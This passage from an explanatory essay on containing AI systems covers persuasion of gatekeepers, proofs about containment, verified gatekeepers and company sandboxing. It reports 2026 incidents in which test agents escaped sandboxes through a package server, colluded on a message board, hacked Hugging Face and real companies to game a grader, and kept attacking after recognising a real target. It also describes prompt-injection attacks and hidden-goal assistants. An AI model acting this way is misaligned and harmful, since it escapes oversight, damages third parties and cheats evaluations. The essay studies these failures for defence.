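Skilled people are less persuasive than the models even in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to messages as short and slow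 as the debaters' own did. That is encouraging for containment, because a gatekeeper can limit the length and speed of messages without knowing anything about the system's goals. The effects also faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

However, a gatekeeper does harm by acting, and people's opinions don't reliably predict their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. A model that did poorly in an opinion survey might therefore still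 be good at getting a gatekeeper to act. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the effect was concentrated among people who already sympathized with the cause.

Counting manipulative cues would be an unreliable way for gatekeepers to tell whether an AI's manipulation is working. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested one model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour when instructed to, but how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

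The effects are much smaller when persuasion is occasional and covert. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some people's chatbots covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever it was relevant. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was small partly because the subject never came up for 40% of that group. A gatekeeper's position is probably closer to the open conversation, because a gatekeeper's job is to read what the system writes.

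In the experiment most like a gatekeeper's decision, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (*LLM Wardens*, 2026) asked 120 people to make decisions with an AI system's help, such as whom to hire or which files a coding assistant could use. Some of the assistants had a hidden goal, which in the coding task was access to the person's entire home folder. People's decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time. When a second, weaker model followed the conversation and privately warned them, this fell to 30.4%. The experiment was small, people had little at stake, and some might have made the same decisions anyway.

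The warnings also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. When asked for file access, though, suspicious users rarely refused outright and usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the particular file the assistant needed. In such cases, a tighter box makes the assistant very little less useful.

### A thousand decisions

None of these experiments measured the error rate of a trained gatekeeper who knows that the system may be hostile. That rate could be far lower than the rates for ordinary participants, but even a very low rate makes an error likely over enough decisions. If a gatekeeper is right 99.9% of the time and each decision is independent of the others, the chance of making no errors is about 37% over 1,000 decisions and less than 1% over 5,000. To have a 99% chance of making no errors over 1,000 decisions,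 the gatekeeper would have to be right about 99.999% of the time.

Real decisions are unlikely to be independent. For example, errors may cluster in particular people. Suppose that nine gatekeepers in ten never make a mistake and the tenth is wrong 1% of the time. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but a gatekeeper picked at random has about a 90% chance of making 1,000 decisions without an error. If all ten share the work equally, the chance falls back to about 37%, because the error-prone gatekeeper makes 100 of the decisions.

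Gatekeepers may also make more errors as the work goes on. Attention fades with repetition, and users of today's agents approve nearly every request. A capable system might also learn from refusals and choose its requests accordingly, so the error rate on routine requests would be a poor guide to the risk of approving a dangerous one. But an early decision can also protect against later errors, since catching a single escape attempt may be reason enough to shut the system down.

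Adding more gatekeepers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Guillotine requires five of its seven administrators to agree before anyone loosens the restrictions. If each administrator wrongly agreed one time in a thousand, independently of the rest, the chance of at least five wrongly agreeing to the same request would be about two in 100 trillion. That estimate isn't credible, because an argument good enough to convince one administrator may well convince the others.

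### Making containment the main strategy

Some people are more optimistic. In an online debate in 2025, one advocate of containment argued that it should take priority as an immediate safety strategy while alignment research continues. Pessimists often compare containing a superintelligence to playing chess against a vastly better player, where defeat is certain even if nobody can predict the winning move. The advocate replied that this comparison is misleading because the people who build the box also set the rules. He or she argued that they can start with a king and three rooks against a bare king, so the opponent's skill hardly matters.

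In practice, this would mean cutting the system off from the internet and making it harder for it to manipulate staff. Staff would learn to resist persuasion, work in shifts and have no power to release the system themselves. Its answers would be dry and would avoid certain subjects. Even a badly aligned system might do valuable work in drug development or materials science under these conditions. The case for containment also rests on the claim that partial containment gains time, whereas partial alignment could be catastrophic.

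The point about chess is a good one, but it depends on knowing all the rules. A king and three rooks win because the other king can't break them. A computer's builders can rarely be sure they know them all, as Lampson found when he tried to list the channels by which information could leave one. Each useful output also gives the AI back some ability to affect the outside world. Staff who can't open the box can still carry a flawed design out of it, which is the kind of escape that Yudkowsky's rules left out. The plan also suits a few machines in known places better than it suits today's AI, which runs in many copies and includes open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

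The claim that a box gives developers time is stronger. If a box holds a moderately capable system for two years, developers have two years to study it. But they have to use the time for that and keep the box shut as the system improves.

Commercial pressure favours looser limits, because they bring an immediate benefit that customers can see, while the added risk is uncertain and may fall mostly on other people. Chalmers expected financial and military competition to push developers towards ignoring constraints that slowed them down. An advocate of containment accepted that companies would have less incentive to adopt it, and concluded that governments would have to require it, much as they regulate nuclear power plants.

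## What mathematical proofs show about containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a 1930s result about what computers can calculate to prove that containment is impossible. The proof is short and correct, but it uses "contain" in a special sense and rules out much less than the title suggests.

### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues define the containment problem in terms of a program R and its input D, which for an advanced AI might be the state of the whole world. Solving the problem requires two procedures. The first, Harm(R, D), returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE if it would not. It must always finish and be right about every program and every input. The second, Control(R, D), blocks R if the answer is TRUE and runs it if the answer is FALSE.

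The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. This is often easy to tell, but not for a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Watching it run would settle the question only if it stopped. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

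Now take any program T and any input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm(T, I), which has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm people.

The proof applies Harm to HaltHarm without running HaltHarm. T is an isolated calculation, so the first step hurts no one, and the program reaches the second step only if T stops. Harm therefore returns TRUE exactly when T stops on I. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

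This result also applies to the containment problem, because Control cannot determine whether to run a program without the output of Harm. To extend the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any other program and has at least one action that harms people. It could then behave like HaltHarm for any T and I, and no single procedure could always classify it correctly.

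### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem means that no scanner can stop every harmful program and pass every harmless one, so a company whose AI agents write and run their own code cannot count on one to screen that code without error.

People can still show that a particular program is safe. Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss, extends the halting result to almost any question about what programs do. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. But programmers write password checkers and show that they work, because they only have to understand the program they are checking.

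An even simpler program reads 1,000 numbers, writes 1 if their total is even or 0 if it is odd, and then stops. Its loop runs exactly 1,000 times, so the program must stop. Only one instruction writes anything, and it writes one bit. If that bit only turns a lamp on or off, and neither setting can hurt anybody, the program is harmless.

A box does not have to predict harm in order to hold, either. Take any program T, however unpredictable, and run it inside an outer program that cuts it off after a million steps. The outer program writes 1 if T finished in time and 0 if it did not, and lets nothing else out. It always stops and always writes one bit, whatever T does. HaltHarm might reach its second step in there, but it could affect only the lamp. The proof assumes a machine with some harmful action available, and the purpose of a box is to take such actions away. (The hardware has to enforce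 the limits, of course, which is where Lampson's covert channels cause trouble.)

The proof's definition of containment is also unusually demanding. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it act when it would not. A gatekeeper who blocks everything fails the second condition, as does one who runs only programs already proven safe. The second gatekeeper will always reject some harmless programs, however long anyone searches for proofs, which makes the system less useful but does not make it less safe.

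The theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. A closed computer with 300 bits of memory has only 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Waiting that long is impractical, because 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. Time limits are more useful. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can judge whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but point out that developers could build models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every model to reach a final state in a finite number of steps. The difficulty is finding operations for which "aligned" has a precise meaning and which can be combined into a capable system.

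Alfonseca and colleagues concede some of these points. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, described containment as impossible in principle, whereas the 2021 version says this only of "total" containment. The 2021 version also allows for approximate methods with an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero. This is less reassuring if the programs come from an adversary, because an error rate measured on ordinary programs is a poor guide to how well the checker will handle a program designed to fool it.

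Busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most marks before stopping, illustrate the difficulty. No general method can identify them, and in 2021 even the case of programs with five internal states was unsettled. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled that case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem is still undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues also doubt that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, could help with superintelligence. Verification works on restricted kinds of programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, and they think tackling problems like epidemics and climate change requires machines without those restrictions. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what people will want from AI, not part of the theorem.

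### Broader claims of uncontrollability

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) goes further and argues that people cannot have both complete control over an advanced AI and complete safety. It distinguishes four kinds of control, using a self-driving car as an example. Under explicit control, a car told "Please stop the car!" stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and stops at the gym because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

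His argument against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders an AI to "Disobey!", it can obey only by disobeying, so there is at least one order it cannot carry out. This is true but has little to do with safety, since a car that responds to "Disobey!" with an error message can still stop when the passenger tells it to. His argument against delegated control is philosophical. He says an AI that acted on what people would want if they were much wiser would serve that improved humanity and not the present one. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety.

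Yampolskiy's argument depends largely on his demand for 100% certainty. He holds that partial safety does not count when human existence is at stake. But a box that failed once in a million years would be far better than one that failed every year, and neither would meet his standard. He also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks a solution for it would cover easier cases too. However, an impossibility result for the worst case does not extend to easier systems, which may still be controllable, and he agrees that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable.

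Yampolskiy takes some of his evidence from control theory. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, because they cannot model one. But a regulator with a limited task can work with much less information about the system. For example, a fuse cuts off any appliance that draws too much current, and its designer need not know what the appliance is for.

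He quotes another writer's argument that is harder to answer and does not depend on computability. Even if developers prove that one AI program is safe, someone else can remove its safeguards, or build another system without any, and distribute the result too widely for anyone to recall it.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* combines the undecidability theorem with four other limits. One is Yampolskiy's paradox. Two others are that moral rules are hard to write as code and that an AI might resist correction. These are serious problems for alignment, but containment is supposed to work whatever the system's motives are.

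The remaining limit comes from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that its own reasoning is sound. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the results will be good, and its task is to design a more powerful successor. It will generally be unable to prove that the successor's reasoning is trustworthy. This is an obstacle for AI systems that improve themselves, but an outside checker can still verify a particular proof.

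Haider's "complete control" includes predicting everything the AI does, which containment does not require. Nobody can predict where a roulette ball will land, but it will land in one of the numbered pockets. The same objection applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper that uses results by Kurt Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Haider's title is stronger than Haider's practical advice, which is that developers should accept imperfect containment and use partial verification, monitoring and human oversight to reduce the risk.

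### Letting through only what has a proof

Even if nobody can judge every program, a gatekeeper can require a proof of safety before allowing an action. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make an especially ambitious case for this approach in *Provably safe systems*. It relies on proofs being easy to check, even though they can be very hard to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, but a program of only 300 lines can check any of them quickly. Even a hostile AI far more intelligent than its operators could not get a false theorem past a correct checker.

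Breaking a proof into parts makes it much easier to find. If there are two options at every step, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, while two separate 20-step proofs have only about two million in total.

Tegmark and Omohundro build on "proof-carrying code", an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. People would write the specification, with help from AI. AI could write the program and the proof, but not the software that checks the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also want to build these checks into hardware, so that a DNA synthesizer, a drone or an AI chip would not operate without a valid proof. They consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify easily, so they would use AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

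"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that people can control AGI only by building systems that provably meet safety requirements. The argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. The paper concludes that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate the property, which a malicious AI may find. But a proof can exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof may still be safe.

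*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general framework with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can examine. The certificate may be an absolute proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

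Suppose an AI controls the outlet of a water tank that holds 100 units and now contains 95. The world model allows between 0 and 2 units to flow in each hour, and the specification is that the tank must not overflow. The AI proposes to let out 2 units an hour for the next day. The level cannot rise under this plan, so the verifier approves it. If the AI instead proposed to let out only 1 unit an hour, the level could pass 100 after five hours, so the verifier would reject the plan whatever the AI's reasons for proposing it.

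This is containment in the strict sense, because it does not depend on the AI's goals. It is also compatible with any physical box and any training method.

### The model and the world

The proof covers only a model of the world. If a storm sends 4 units an hour into the tank while the outlet releases 2, the tank will start to overflow after two and a half hours, even though the plan has a valid certificate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to building the argument that a system is safe, counts how well the verified model matches the actual system as part of a proof's quality. The computer can also differ from its model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

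They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If people are involved, the model can allow for a range of behaviour, and the verifier then has to approve the plan for every possibility in that range. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

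If the chance of error, ε, is 1 in 10,000 each hour, the chance of avoiding any error is about 99.8% over a day but only 42% over a year. Guarantees are therefore much stronger for short periods, and operators can require the AI to seek new approval at the end of each period. But people must estimate ε from data and judgement, and the proof cannot show that their estimate is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a dangerous AI would have to predict the results of complicated plans, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This may not help the verifier, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to be good enough for every plan the AI might propose. The AI's own knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can check. Their better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about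 the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that regulators and others can challenge them.

Imperfect models can still be very valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Monitoring can help too. A sensor on the tank's inlet could raise an alarm if inflow exceeded 2 units an hour, and a simple backup system could open a spillway. The backup matters because switching off the main controller can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

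The specification may be even harder to get right than the world model. "The tank must not overflow" is easy to express in mathematics, but "the chatbot must never give harmful advice" is not. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute may work well until a capable AI starts optimizing for it, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

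### Where the work stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Its original aims were to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a gatekeeper that verifies its outputs.

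Those plans have changed. The programme was going to fund a team to develop specialized AI for this work, but Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. In May 2026, the current director, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

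Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. Such a firewall could be very useful, but it would protect other computers from attack rather than put a powerful AI behind a gatekeeper.

HACMS, an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. But the effort needed to verify software has always been a major obstacle, and it has risen steeply with the size of the system.

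Ammann thinks AI tools could change that, and automated provers have been improving for years. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a large collection called MetaMath in 2020, and that a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. But people had already proved those theorems, and a real controller may be much harder to verify. Ammann thinks a conventional proof of stability may be infeasible for a neural network that runs a power grid. A promising alternative is for AI to search for a compact mathematical certificate that a small, trusted program can check. One kind of certificate is a quantity, similar to energy, that always falls as the system runs, which shows that the system will settle down.

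A gatekeeper that has to approve an action within seconds cannot wait for a long proof search. But developers could prove a controller safe once and use it many times, which is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues expect costs to fall after the initial investment.

Even when proofs become easier to find, people still have to decide what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on what it meant long before anyone could prove it. Nobody has a comparably short and precise statement of "this system will not harm people". Ammann expects that as AI does more of the work of finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

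Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case. The AI can still exploit a gap in the specification. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that deletes the list will pass. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this. That omission is easy to notice in a sorting program, but a similar one could be very hard to find in the specification for a power grid.

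## How companies contain AI agents, and the failures of 2026

Companies have put AI agents to work without waiting for proofs. They contain them with ordinary security tools, such as permissions, sandboxes, virtual machines and filters on network traffic. The aim is to limit the blast radius, the most damage a system could do with the access it has, rather than to seal the system off.

### Limiting the damage

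In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *How we contain Claude across products*, an unusually detailed account of this approach. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. By May, Claude routinely had that much access because the access made Anthropic's developers more productive.

Anthropic separates the chance of a failure from the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the possible damage has grown as models have gained abilities and access. Total risk can therefore rise even as models become more reliable. If failures became ten times rarer but each did a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage would be ten times higher. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because the damage the model could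 do was too great.

Trouble can come from a careless or malicious user, from the model itself or from an outside attacker. Attackers often use prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a shared file. Limiting an agent's access works in all these cases. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests sandboxes, describes a setup in which programs inside the sandbox hold only a meaningless placeholder, and a filter outside replaces it with the real password when a request is going to the approved site.

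Companies also train models to resist such attacks, and they use classifiers, programs that flag suspicious activity. These safeguards are good but imperfect. In one set of tests, prompt injections got past Claude Opus 4.7 on about 0.1% of single attempts, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier catches about 83% of actions that overstep the agent's task. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time, according to Willison. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude from doing so.

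An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 exposed a kind of attack that such safeguards can hardly catch. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like a routine task but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. The request came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and a human contractor would probably have followed the instructions too. Blocking the outgoing connection would still have prevented the leak, as would keeping the credentials where Claude could not read them.

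Microsoft came to a similar view with an agent that maintains cloud services. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials kept it autonomous but increased the risk. As a compromise, Microsoft moved control from the model to the software that runs it.

### Three ways to isolate an agent

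Anthropic isolates each of its three main products differently, depending on what the agent needs and what the user can be expected to understand.

The chat service claude.ai runs Claude's code in a temporary container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's own servers. The files in it last for one session, and the code cannot reach the user's computer. The damage the code could do is very small, but so is the range of work, because Claude cannot use the files on that computer or keep a workspace between sessions. The security problem is mostly the traditional one of protecting Anthropic's servers and protecting its customers from each other.

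Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, where it is much more useful and could do much more damage. At first it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change files, run commands or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably reasonable, and a careful user might have approved just as many. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, a problem that appeared within weeks.

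Anthropic then put a sandbox around the agent. Inside it, Claude can read files and change those in its workspace without asking, but it has no network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%. The tighter boundary made the agent more convenient because the user no longer had to supervise everything it did inside the sandbox.

The user still has to judge the remaining requests, which requires some understanding of the commands. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting helps only if they notice the agent going wrong, which gets harder as the commands become more complicated or several agents work at once. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run its own code before Claude Code had asked whether the user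 trusted it. The company fixed them by making Claude Code wait to read such projects until the user agrees to trust them.

Claude Cowork is for general office work, and its users may not know what a command does. Anthropic therefore runs Claude's code in a full virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen, and keeps passwords outside it. Users cannot lift these limits by giving approval, so the limits do not depend on anyone paying attention.

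Containing Cowork in a virtual machine has greater drawbacks than containing the other products. A virtual machine takes longer to start, and in the first version, any failure at startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent outside the virtual machine so that it could still respond and help with the problem, and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says this change made little difference to security. A virtual machine also keeps out the monitoring software that companies install on their employees' computers. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but they cannot watch activity inside in real time. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to provide both isolation and reliable logs, but in practice isolation can interfere with logging.

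### What an approved destination permits

Most useful agents need to connect to something, so companies give them an allowlist of approved internet addresses. Approving even one address permits everything the agent can do there, which makes the permission broader than it seems. Similarly, letting an assistant telephone your bank lets them do whatever the bank allows by telephone.

Anthropic learned from an outside report that attackers could steal Cowork users' files through a destination on the product's allowlist. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so those servers were on the list, but they also accept file uploads from any customer. An attacker who got a malicious file into a user's folder could have Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, so the theft didn't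 require an escape from the sandbox.

Anthropic now treats each approved address as a "capability grant", and the repaired filter also checks whether a request belongs to the current user's session. An approved address is a modern version of the bill in Lampson's paper, a legitimate output that can also carry other information. CoSAI, an AI security industry group, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, the permissions of an agent that handled gym reservations specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on.

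Anthropic itself had written the filter that failed. The standard isolation tools, which other people had attacked and repaired for years, held up. Custom software is often the weakest part of a container, but it is hard to avoid because somebody has to connect the standard parts to the product.

An approved service may also have permissions that the agent lacks. If an agent can reach a server and the server can reach the internet, the agent may be able to reach the internet through it, which is how OpenAI's agents got out.

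### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe how it happened.

OpenAI trained and tested its agents in sandboxes, many of which had no direct access to the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package server that could fetch packages from outside. Many agents used the same credentials for this server.

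On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed for its task, so it left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. The agents' shared credentials already let them write to the server, so they did not have to hack it. By 26 May, some agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the unauthorized internet access.

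Training and testing continued. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and investigators traced the activity to the evaluation and its improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents generated so much traffic that the server crashed. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. But the leaders of the response still did not know how significant the message board was, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to the internet and rebuilt the message board.

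Several agents were stuck on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and began looking for the answers on Hugging Face. They found credentials that users had accidentally made public and combined them with previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

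Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the internal team first noticed something wrong. It made the connection after an alert about unusual activity inside its network, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. By late July, Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

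### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents ran without the classifiers, instructions and automatic review that protect its public products. OpenAI also had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but the software did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI later found that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

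After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. Adding the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's products could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but the figure comes from what OpenAI calls "preliminary experiments", and the typical reduction may be smaller. The test also measures only how often the model tries to attack, not whether the sandbox would stop it. Developers will keep removing these protections whenever they need to find out what a new model can do.

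The tasks themselves contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent longer reasoning were more likely to use the board. The internal research model behind most of the break-in had been through training that emphasized persistence and working with other agents.

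Earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received a high reward. Such cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also thinks training agents to collaborate with permission made them more likely to collaborate without it. However, some agents that found the message board refused to take part.

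The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the secret string that counted as an answer, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. The agents had spent days attacking another company because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test, a motive that people designing a container are unlikely to have planned for.

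OpenAI has since removed the package server from this research environment. It now puts high-risk code behind two separate network barriers, so breaking through one is not enough to escape. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule addresses the decision of 27 June more directly than any new barrier does.

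### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. Four of the six runs involved the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

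The tests came from an outside company, Irregular, and Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open, so Claude did not have to escape from anything to get online. Neither company noticed until Anthropic's review in July, although the first of these incidents had happened in April.

In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company with the same name as a real one. It broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognized in its written reasoning that the target was real, but continued. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security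 company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third case, an internal research model compromised an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. None of the organizations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

The ratio of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, does not measure how often Claude escapes from sandboxes, because there was no barrier to escape from and the search was incomplete. In August Anthropic found that it had missed some runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and Claude to review those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

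Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, changing the evidence that the internet was real. Clearer evidence made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's original decision to stop also became less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

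In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models' outputs stated, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation.

The new explanation matters for alignment, but the fix for the containment failure is the same under either explanation. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. All four came from the same supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats this as evidence of a supply-chain problem rather than four separate failures. It was also a common-cause failure, because the test environments shared an error that using several models or running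 many tests did not protect against. The company now sets requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

### A British test with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers for a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

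By these figures, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about one in five. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

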